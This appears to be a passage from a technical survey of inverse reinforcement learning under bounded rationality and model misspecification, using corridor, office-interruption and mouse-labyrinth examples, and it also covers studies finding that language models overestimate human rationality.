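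People who know how everything works may still take a detour because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a maze where a player wants one of three gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. A player may head for a gem, realize that reaching it takes a second key, and go back for one. A player who uses up a key too early may never reach the gem.

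In their model, the player searches for a plan until it has considered a randomly chosen number of states, follows the resulting partial plan, and then searches again. The likelihood of a recording, given a goal, is therefore a sum over all the partial plans the player might have made. There are too many of these plans to list, so the learner keeps a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a guess's plan only when the recording reaches the plan's end or departs from it, and gives more weight to guesses that match what the player does.

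In one recording, the player picks up a key and then goes back for another needed to reach the blue gem. A noisy-rational learner continued to favor the yellow gem, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely error. In a small pilot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer the player's goal in ten recordings. The limited-planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human inferences, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational learner's.

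Modeling limited planning can also save computation. A standard noisy-rational learner computes in advance how to act in every state for every possible goal. In the gem maze, which has about 100,000 states, this took 3,326 seconds, and the learner still did no better than chance. The limited-planning learner took 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds for each further step, and it identified the correct gem 74% of the time. In a taxi grid with 125 states, however, the noisy-rational learner was more accurate three-quarters of the way through a recording, at 92% against 67%.

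Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried their method on recordings of five people. Three-quarters of the way through a recording, it identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. In every test, the learner had a list of 3 to 20 possible goals that included the right one, which someone recording office work would rarely have.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much planning each person does. In their example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The noisy-rational model can't explain the switch if the best route to the orange star is no longer than before, because its probabilities depend on how good a route is and not on how hard it is to find. Jacob and colleagues average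 over the possible planning budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) P(a | s, R, b)

Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a search that looks 20 moves ahead also produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves. With these methods, summing over all the budgets takes no longer than the calculation for the largest one.

In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model. This was an easy test because the simulated walkers planned exactly as the method assumes. The method recovered their planning budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues think the remaining errors probably came from wrong estimates of the rewards. A learner may therefore misjudge what someone wants even when it knows how far ahead they plan.

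The gains were much smaller with human data. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best alternative, although the inferred budgets rose, as expected, with players' ratings and the time they had. In a game where people described colors to each other, the method did slightly better than the alternative when the researchers grouped games by skill and slightly worse when they grouped them by difficulty. Neither game tests the inference of unknown preferences very well, since the chess model, for example, assumes that players want to win.

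### Familiar routines

People also save effort by combining things they already know how to do. Cundy and Filan describe a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a landmark by driving to the driver's own workplace, one block past the landmark, and then coming back. The driver knows the way to work and doesn't look for a shorter route. A learner that considers each turn separately may infer that the driver likes something near the workplace.

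In Cundy and Filan's model, people make noisy-rational choices among whole routines as well as single steps. The recording doesn't show where a routine begins or ends, so the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of every way of dividing the recording into routines and steps. If any stretch might be a routine, there are 512 ways to divide a ten-step recording and 524,288 for a 20-step one. Cundy and Filan list all the divisions that fit the available routines, which they say is impractical for long recordings and complex routines.

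Without this correction, the ordinary Bayesian learner in their simulations gave the true reward a lower probability as it received more recordings of the taxi driver. In another test, a learner that had to infer both the driver's routines and the reward gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the ordinary learner gave it less than 0.03.

Cundy and Filan also used recordings of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Their model assumed that players had routines for reaching well-known pages, such as the one on the United States. The learner had to distinguish a player's target from a random page that was equally far away. Adding routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers left out games where players used the back button, so the test excluded many of the clearest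 cases of people correcting a mistake.

These models treat a person's limits as fixed or randomly varying, but a beginner's detours usually get shorter with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of demonstrators who are still improving: those whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero, and those who gradually approach noisy-rational behavior. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences work in these settings and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

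### What language models assume about people

A language model might remove the need to write an equation for each human weakness, since its training text contains many explanations of why people do things. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked in text why someone made a choice. But a reasonable explanation can still be wrong, especially if the model overestimates how rational people are.

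Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They first asked models to predict human choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

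They then tested how GPT-4o infers preferences, using 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment. In one, someone takes a bag containing only candy X and leaves a bag containing candies A and B. The task was to rank the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person liked X. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with a model that treats choosers as noisily rational. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation between GPT-4o and people fell to 0.87.

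So GPT-4o interprets other people's choices much as humans do, but both may overestimate how rational the chooser is. This is another reason not to treat agreement with human judges as proof of accuracy. Still, participants in the restaurant experiments readily considered temptation when the map showed a donut shop on the way to the cafe, and there was no such clue in the candy choices. A language model may likewise interpret a detour better if its input includes what the person passed and not only a list of moves.

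Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and studies that include later models address the question less directly. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a game in which players do best by guessing how far ahead their opponents will reason. Models often lost because they overestimated how far ahead the human players would reason. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

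Other studies look at the choices models make themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models answer preference questions more like humans do, but often answer belief questions more rationally.

Similar choices may also have different causes in people and models. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between standard and premium products. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need. People shift in the same direction, and according to one theory of human choice, they do so because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. In the ten models where the researchers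 could measure these changes in attention, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both. A language model that interprets people by analogy with its own choices could therefore predict a detour correctly but be wrong about the reason for it.

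## How large the error gets when the model of the person is wrong

A learner that models temptation, false beliefs or short-sighted planning infers the right reward only if the person has that weakness, and to about the assumed degree. Every such model is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Some researchers have proved that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, while others have proved that a tiny modeling error can make the inferred reward useless. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and recordings with pauses fit some of these assumptions better than others.

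### Any reward can explain any behavior

Behavior alone cannot determine both a person's reward function and the correct model of the person, so a learner cannot avoid choosing a model by inferring the two together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. The learner sees only the resulting policy, but sees it perfectly, so the proof does not depend on a shortage of data.

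For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The simplest such planner produces the policy whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Recording the person in more buildings would not help, because the planner can specify what the person does in every building.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor always takes two paces, stands still for three ticks, takes two more paces and goes through the door. The first three explanations in this table are among the simplest possible. An onlooker might give the fourth, and the fifth is its reverse.

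| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the pause is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Performs the seven actions whatever the reward | Part of the routine |
| A point for each of the seven actions at its moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what the person wanted |
| To avoid each of the seven actions, which loses a point | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Exactly what the person least wanted |
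| To get through the door soon | Heads for the door, but wrongly believes for three ticks that it is locked | A mistake that loses 3 points |
| To stay away from the door as long as possible | Plans in the same way, but for the opposite of what they want | Three points gained by accident |

The first three explanations are simple because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, since the planner and the reward are together enough to compute it. The fifth explanation is the fourth with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Favoring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The same ambiguity exists at the fork in the corridor, where someone who prefers room B but has a negative β, and so usually picks the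 room they like less, would also choose A 80% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones, but they call this a conjecture, and the proof does not show it. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is in each situation, and the policy alone does not contain this information. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

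Whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward function that fits the recording gives it at least half of the greatest possible *regret*, the shortfall from the best it could have done. To avoid this, a designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which concern what people want or how sensibly they pursue it and which no recording can confirm. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. The noisy-rational model also includes one, that β is positive, which rules out the reversed explanation.

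### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how much a learner can infer with weak assumptions of this kind. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A noisy-rational learner can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that models only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

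Their learner represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. In one version, the designer already knows the rewards for some tasks. The learner first adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behavior on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess about the reward in each remaining task until the predicted behavior matches the demonstrator's. The other version has no known rewards. It assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it starts with a network that imitates an optimal planner and then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Both versions assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

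Shah and colleagues tested reward inference on twelve simulated demonstrators in grid mazes. One was optimal, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and six were noisy versions of these. They measured how much of the available reward a machine would earn by planning with the inferred reward. On average, it earned 67% if the learner assumed an optimal demonstrator and 80% if it assumed a noisy-rational one. Learning the demonstrator's planner raised this to about 90% with known rewards and 86% without them. When the version without known rewards did not start from an optimal planner, the machine earned only 3%, which agrees with the impossibility proof.

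But the network is an imprecise planner. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning earned 98%, while both learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion seems too pessimistic given their full results. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 72%, because it fell to 9% when the otherwise optimal demonstrator acted noisily. Exact planning is better only when the designer assumes the right amount of noise.

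This method might work well for a slow interface, because the interface affects every task in a similar way and a designer could measure its effect by asking people to go straight to the door. None of the demonstrators took phone calls, and an interruption of that kind is harder to learn with this method because it may be unrelated to the map or the reward, which are the network's only inputs.

### When a small error stays small

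Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is wrong. They represent the reward as a list of numbers, θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Their first result is that if actions can take any value in a continuous range, then for any recording and any model, some possible demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but has a true reward far from the inferred one. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers give the highest reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when it is near 1. The recording contains one choice, the number 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the demonstrator greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers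 next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the demonstrator's policy hardly differs from the one the model predicts.

This requires a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, and a recording that is not typical of the demonstrator. Pauses in robot recordings look a little like such a quirk, because an operator who lets go of the controls sends a command of exactly zero. But if the operator does this on a fifth of all ticks, the model's error is not tiny, because it is wrong about a fifth of the behavior. The proof does not apply to the corridor, because the walker has only a few possible actions.

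The second result gives a limit on the error. Let p be the demonstrator's true probability for each action and q the probability in the learner's model, both for the true reward. The error in the model is the relative entropy D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Hong and colleagues prove that

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/κ) D.

The number κ comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The curve of an action's log probability against θ must bend downward everywhere, at a rate of at least κ. So once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small maze in which this fails, because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

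With unlimited data, the learner chooses the θ that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. That average can exceed the average at the true θ by at most D, because no model can predict the actions better than the true probabilities do. If the curve of average log-probability against θ bends downward at a rate of at least κ, and the true θ is a distance d from the chosen one, then the average at the true θ is at least κd²/2 below the peak. So κd²/2 is at most D, and the error d is at most √(2D/κ), which shrinks as κ grows.

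### Pauses and the bound

Hong and colleagues require both the model and the demonstrator's true behavior to meet the condition, and the behavior of a person whose attention lapses does not. A walker who stands still inattentively on 15.8% of ticks waits on at least that share of ticks, however much they care about time. As the cost of a tick rises, the log-probability of waiting therefore levels off instead of continuing to bend downward. With β set to 1, this change begins at a cost of about 0.92, where the attentive walker would wait on 28% of ticks.

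The argument for unlimited data depends only on the curvature of the learner's model, so the bound can still hold. The noisy-rational model curves downward in the corridor, but only slightly when waits are rare. A cost of 2.94 per tick corresponds to waiting 5% of the time. If the learner considers costs up to that value, κ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the factor 2/κ is about 42.

For the recording with 20% waits, D is 0.14 and the bound on the error in the inferred cost is 2.4. The actual error is 1.56, from 2.94 down to 1.39. If phone calls raise waits to two-thirds of all ticks, D rises to 1.38 and the bound to 7.6. The actual error is then 3.6, enough to make the inferred cost of time negative. So the bound holds for pauses but barely limits the error, because the model is too far from the behavior.

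Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, had false beliefs about the controls or were still learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a policy to copy them, and moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play toward that policy. The learner inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as its model got closer to the policy.

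This result is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a model of people, but the test was favorable. The reward had only one unknown number, and every change to the model made it more accurate. Real improvements may correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it. The copied policy also chose each action based only on the game's current state, so it could not represent a player who stays distracted for several seconds.

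### What each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) test accuracy differently, by asking whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data and generally allow any reward function.

A learner that assumes optimal behavior fails both tests if its model of the person is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model still finds the correct best policies, as long as the person has some chance of taking each action and is always most likely to take the best one.

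The walker who waits on 20% of ticks meets this condition. The learner underestimates the cost of time but still correctly infers that the best action in this corridor is to walk to the door. The demonstrator who stands still for three ticks out of four at one spot does not meet the condition, because the most likely action there is to wait, and the learner infers that waiting there is best. Pauses spread thinly along the corridor therefore do less harm on this test than pauses concentrated in one place, as they would be with a slow gripper.

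The ranking of all policies is much more easily distorted. It stays correct if the learner assumes the wrong value of β, but not under any other error. In the corridor calculation, β likewise canceled out when the learner compared the preference for room A with the penalty for a step. The ranking result requires β to be the same in every state, so it does not apply to an operator who is careful near the object and careless on the way to it.

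These guarantees also do not extend to a new building. If the layout or the effects of actions change, none of the standard models can ensure that the best policy under the inferred reward is also best under the true reward, even when the model of the person is perfect.

Errors in two other parts of the model disrupt even the best policies: γ, the person's discount factor for delayed rewards, and the learner's account of what each action does. The second kind of error is likely in recordings with pauses, for example when a gripper responds late and the learner assumes it responds immediately.

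### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2023 analysis counts two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it doesn't measure how much damage a slightly wrong discount factor does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the damage can be large. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the rewards are more or less unrelated. For any error in the discount factor, however small, the learner can end up with a reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

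The proof changes the reward without changing behavior. Each place gets a number Φ, and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. For someone with discount factor γ, these terms cancel over successive moves, so they don't affect what that person does. A learner that assumes γ is 0.99 therefore can't tell the true reward from one with such terms added, calculated with 0.99. But if the person's γ is really 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and each move to s′ is worth an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 at the painting and 0 elsewhere, every arrival at the painting is worth an extra 10 points, although nothing in the recording suggests that the person likes it.

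Small mistakes about the effects of actions cause similar distortions. Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time, and the reward adds 1 point for success and subtracts 9 for failure, so a step is worth 0 points on average. If the learner's model uses a 91% success rate instead, it values a step at 0.1 points. Multiplying both point values by a thousand increases that error to 100 points.

A designer can exclude many of these cases by limiting the reward functions that the learner considers. In the corridor, a reward function with only a penalty per tick and a value for each room cannot include a separate reward at the painting. Skalse and Abate accept that such limits may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function must still be among those that remain.

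### Why the two analyses disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures an error in the reward. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying a reward by 100 creates a large distance without changing what the person wants, while two very small rewards can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders.

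Suppose the person at the fork is nearly indifferent between the rooms. If β is 1, the person picks room A 50.25% of the time when A is worth 0.01 points more than B, and 49.75% of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The two rewards are a negligible 0.02 apart by Hong and colleagues' measure, but 1 apart on Skalse and Abate's scale, which is the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward allows reversals like this, but here a machine that always picks the wrong room loses the person only 0.01 points each time.

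The two sides also make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes the hidden payments in the discounting example, and they average over the recordings a person might produce. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, so the guarantee fails if there is a single bad case. They add that a probabilistic version might be more relevant when the designer knows which rewards are likely.

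In practice, the results differ less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues also derive a bound on D when the discount factor is wrong, and it is proportional to the error in that factor. But with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound only guarantees that D is at most 200. In the corridor, a D of 1.38 was already too large to give a useful bound.

The worst cases remain despite the more recent proofs by Kim and colleagues on imperfect demonstrators and by Skalse and Abate on hyperbolic discounters.

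### Worse than ignoring the recording

Worst cases do not show what usually happens, so Chan and colleagues tested 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, and each reward had four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The researchers recorded up to 30 steps of behavior from simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error. The learner then calculated the exact probability of every candidate. The researchers used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the learner's answer.

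They scored the learner by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. A learner that ignores the recording and treats all 64 candidate rewards as equally likely has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. When the learner wrongly assumed that people were noisily rational, its log loss could exceed 4.16, which is worse than ignoring the recording.

A phone call can also make a learner confident in the wrong model of a person. Suppose the learner considers only two candidates, a hurried person who waits on 5% of ticks and a relaxed one who waits on 20%, and thinks them equally likely. The hurried person then makes ten moves and takes a 20-tick call. The recording is 4²⁰ × (0.80/0.95)¹⁰, or about 200 billion, times as probable under the relaxed candidate. The learner's log loss rises from 0.69 to 26 because it now puts almost all its probability on the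 wrong candidate, and the loss grows with every tick of the call.

When the learner had the right model, some degree of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality. Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation in which a car had to merge between two others. The learner had to infer how much the driver cared about speed, from four possibilities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way in all four cases, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 for ignoring the recording. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

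The short-sighted driver's mistakes were informative because they depended on what the driver wanted. Some pauses may also depend on what a person wants, but a colleague's call usually comes at the same moment whether or not the person is in a hurry. Modeling the call as an interruption can prevent it from distorting the inferred values, but the call is unlikely to provide any information about the first task.

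In many cases, the learner benefited from assuming the right kind of irrationality even when it assumed the wrong degree. Even confusing one form of short-sightedness with another was better than assuming noisy rationality. Similarly, in the corridor calculation, assuming too little inattention still gave a better estimate of room A's value than assuming none. To model a phone call correctly, though, the learner has to assume that the person has a second goal, which no degree of inattention or short-sightedness can represent.

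## Interruptions and several tasks in one recording

Suppose a recording contains 20 steps of an employee's work at a computer. The employee fills in a spreadsheet in steps 1 to 8, answers a colleague's message in steps 9 to 14, and returns to the spreadsheet in steps 15 to 20. Both tasks are sensible, but a learner that assumes one goal per recording has to explain all 20 steps with the same reward.

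To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every step serves either the spreadsheet or the message, and people take a step toward their current goal 90% of the time. If the spreadsheet is the only goal, the recording contains 14 on-goal steps and six off-goal ones. Its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, is

14 ln 0.9 + 6 ln 0.1 = −15.3.

This treats the reply as six separate mistakes in a row, which has a probability of one in a million.

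A learner that can adjust the reward will find a better fit. In the noisy-rational model, if someone picks the spreadsheet step 90% of the time, β times the difference in value between the two steps is ln 9, or 2.2. The employee strongly preferred the spreadsheet for 14 steps and the message for six, but the learner fits a single value to all 20 steps, ln(14/6), or 0.85, which raises the log-likelihood to −12.2. If the designer has fixed β, the learner infers that the employee only mildly prefers the spreadsheet. If the designer has fixed the reward instead, the learner infers that the employee carelessly takes the wrong step 30% of the time. A machine that maximizes the fitted reward never answers the message, while one that copies the fitted probabilities turns to the message at random on 30% of steps.

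### Allowing a change of goal

Now let the learner assume that the employee may switch between the two goals with probability 0.05 at each step. Every step can then be on-goal, but the 19 transitions between steps include two switches:

20 ln 0.9 + 2 ln 0.05 + 17 ln 0.95 = −9.0.

This makes the recording more than 500 times as probable as six mistakes would, and about 26 times as probable as the compromise does. The learner can also infer a separate reward from the message steps, so those steps no longer weaken the apparent preference for the spreadsheet.

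The same numbers determine how short an interruption the learner can detect. Counting an off-goal step as part of a second task raises its probability ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9. Leaving the first task and coming back replaces two probabilities of 0.95 with two of 0.05, which divides the total by 19², or 361. Two off-goal steps gain a factor of only 81, so the learner treats them as errors, but three gain a factor of 729, so it infers a second goal.

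The learner will sometimes mistake an error for an interruption, or the reverse. If an employee opens the wrong file, looks at it and closes it, the learner infers from those three steps that the employee wanted to see the file. If the employee glances at a real message and closes it in two steps, the learner infers a slip. Changing the switching probability moves the length threshold but doesn't solve the problem, because errors and interruptions can be equally long.

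| Probability of switching at each step | Average stretch on one goal | Shortest run that counts as a second goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.20 | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.30 | 3.3 steps | 1 step |

If the learner assumes a 0.30 probability of switching goals at each step, it can explain every slip as a brief switch to another goal. At 0.50, with both goals equally likely at the start, it always gives each of the two kinds of step a probability of one half. Every 20-step recording then has the same log-likelihood, −13.9, so the model fits any behavior equally well and cannot help predict the next step.

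### Inferring the goals as well as the switches

In the office example, the learner is given the two goals. At the first message step, a learner that has seen only the steps so far assigns the second goal a probability of about one third. After another message step, the probability is above 80%. A learner that isn't given the goals usually starts with a guess at each goal's reward and estimates the probability that each step served each goal. It then refits each reward, weighting the steps by those probabilities, and repeats both calculations.

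The simplest methods for handling several intentions assign one reward to each whole recording, so they don't model switches within it. This works when some employees prefer menus and others prefer shortcuts, but it can't separate a message from the spreadsheet work around it. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes one reward per recording, although it infers how many rewards there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that learners do better when they infer this number from the data than when the designer sets it too low or too high.

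Another approach lets the reward drift during a recording. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few maps:

r(s, t) = Σ α(k, t) u(k, s)

Each map u gives every place a score, and the weights α change gradually over time. Ashwood and colleagues tested the method on simulations and on two groups of ten mice exploring a labyrinth with 127 junctions and dead ends. For thirsty mice, it found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the entrance. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, but the entrance became more rewarding after about six seconds. The method predicted unseen recordings much better than methods with a fixed reward.

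Ashwood and colleagues' method would be less suitable for office interruptions. It uses the same weights for all recordings at a given time, so they first selected about 200 similar recordings from each group. Mice may get tired on a similar schedule, but office workers receive messages at different times. The method also assumes that weights change gradually, which fits thirst better than a phone call. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) offers another way to infer rewards that vary over time, also tested on simulations and mice.

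*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models sudden switches between goals, as in the office example. The chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of memory in a method called SWIRL. First, the chance of switching also depends on where the animal is, so a mouse that has just reached the water port becomes more likely to look for something else. In an office, this could let a learner predict that an employee will return to the spreadsheet after sending a reply. Second, the reward can depend on earlier locations as well as the present one.

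Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on 200 simulated recordings of 500 steps each, in a grid where the walker alternated between home and water. Only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately. Its results remained reasonable when the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data. However, scattered noise is easier to distinguish from a goal than an interruption is, because it doesn't move toward any particular state.

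They then used 238 recordings of ten thirsty mice in the labyrinth, again with 500 steps each. SWIRL divided the recordings into stretches of seeking water, going home and exploring, and the water-seeking stretches usually ended at the water port. Versions without both kinds of memory switched goals more often and found water-seeking stretches in which the mouse never reached the port. Adding a fourth goal mostly split exploring into two similar goals.

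In a third test, on 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, a reward with memory predicted behavior worse than one without it. Ke and colleagues think this was because consecutive repeats of the same behavior had been merged into single steps, so some steps could last much longer than others. Engineers who merge long runs of scrolling or typing into single actions may cause the same problem in computer recordings.

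### When a pause becomes a goal

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network that reads the recording in order and estimates the current goal from everything recorded so far. This lets the chance of switching goals depend on factors such as accumulated frustration. In one simulation, a walker heads for a goal but becomes 15 percentage points more likely to give up with each barrier it meets, up to a limit of 90%. From 1,024 recordings, the network recovered the rewards better than a method in which the chance of switching did not depend on earlier events.

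Modeling a second goal did not improve the estimate of the main goal over that of one single-goal learner, which had an average error in expected value of 2.06, compared with 2.40 for the new method. The new method did better on the goal of giving up, with an error of 5.60 against 6.74. A designer who cares only about the main task might therefore gain little from a switching model, although two other single-goal learners did much worse on the main goal, with errors of 5.32 and 6.61.

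Sheng and colleagues also used recordings from a large collection of people steering a robot arm by remote control. With four goals, the method divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling with minor adjustments. The first three are phases of one task, so a change of inferred goal doesn't necessarily mean the operator was interrupted. The method also fits a separate reward to idling, which keeps the operator's hesitation out of the reward for carrying but treats hesitation as something the operator wanted. SWIRL did something similar with the mice in the empty arena, where two of its five rewards strongly favored pausing.

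Better predictions do not show that the inferred goals are real. On the robot recordings, increasing the number of goals from one to six raised the average log-likelihood of unseen steps from −2.52 to −0.82, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the recorded action from 8% to 44%. The improvement showed no sign of leveling off. But with five or more goals, the stretches became too short for Sheng and colleagues to interpret, and the new goals captured brief movements of the gripper. The researchers chose four goals because those were easier to name. Nobody had asked the operators what they were trying to do at each moment, so the study can't show whether even those four were right.

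### Tasks in recorded computer use

People at computers switch tasks often. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a program that turns screen activity into a structured record for agents. It cites earlier studies of interruption in which people spent about three minutes on a stretch of related work and switched between pieces of content about every 19 seconds. In the program's own data, comparable stretches lasted a median of 0.9 minutes. The median gap between the program's captures was 6.1 seconds, which reflects its recording schedule rather than how often the person switched.

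The number of off-goal steps a learner needs to infer a second goal depends heavily on what it counts as a switch. If each recorded step takes five seconds, a three-minute stretch contains 36 steps, and with the probabilities in the office example the learner would need four off-goal steps. If it counts every change of content as a change of goal, the average stretch is less than four steps and a single slip is enough. But an employee who copies figures from a web page into a spreadsheet changes content many times while doing one task.

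Researchers can reduce the problem when they collect the data. *OpenCUA* had people record one described task at a time, and reviewers graded the tasks partly on how clear the goal was. Meta's recordings of ordinary work had no such boundaries. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) tests its method on artificial recordings that merge segments of separate public sessions, so the researchers know where each task begins and ends. But merging sessions does not reproduce the steps someone takes to find their place when they return to a spreadsheet, and a learner could easily misread those steps.

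A language model can use the meaning of what is on the screen as well as the order of the actions. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) infers people's life goals from their computer use. A language model lists the operations it sees, then groups them into stretches that each serve one purpose. The model is prompted not to start a new stretch for small changes within a task, and to respect the user's feedback on goals it suggested earlier, which is evidence the recording lacks. But the stretches have to cover every operation without overlapping, so a stray click must be counted as part of some purposeful action, and the model can't record that someone was working on two tasks at once.

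### Time spent as a sign of liking

Video apps face a related problem when they infer what people like from watch time. Someone may keep watching while deciding whether a video is any good, or leave it playing while doing something else. A learner that equates time with interest will count both as signs of liking the video, just as it might count a pause in a corridor as a sign of liking the view.

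Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, found both kinds of distortion in records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. People watched longer videos for more time even when they had liked, shared or otherwise responded positively to all of them. They also spent time on videos that they marked as disliked, and more so when those videos were longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the expected watch time, w, as a mixture:

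w = p w⁺ + (1 − p) w⁻

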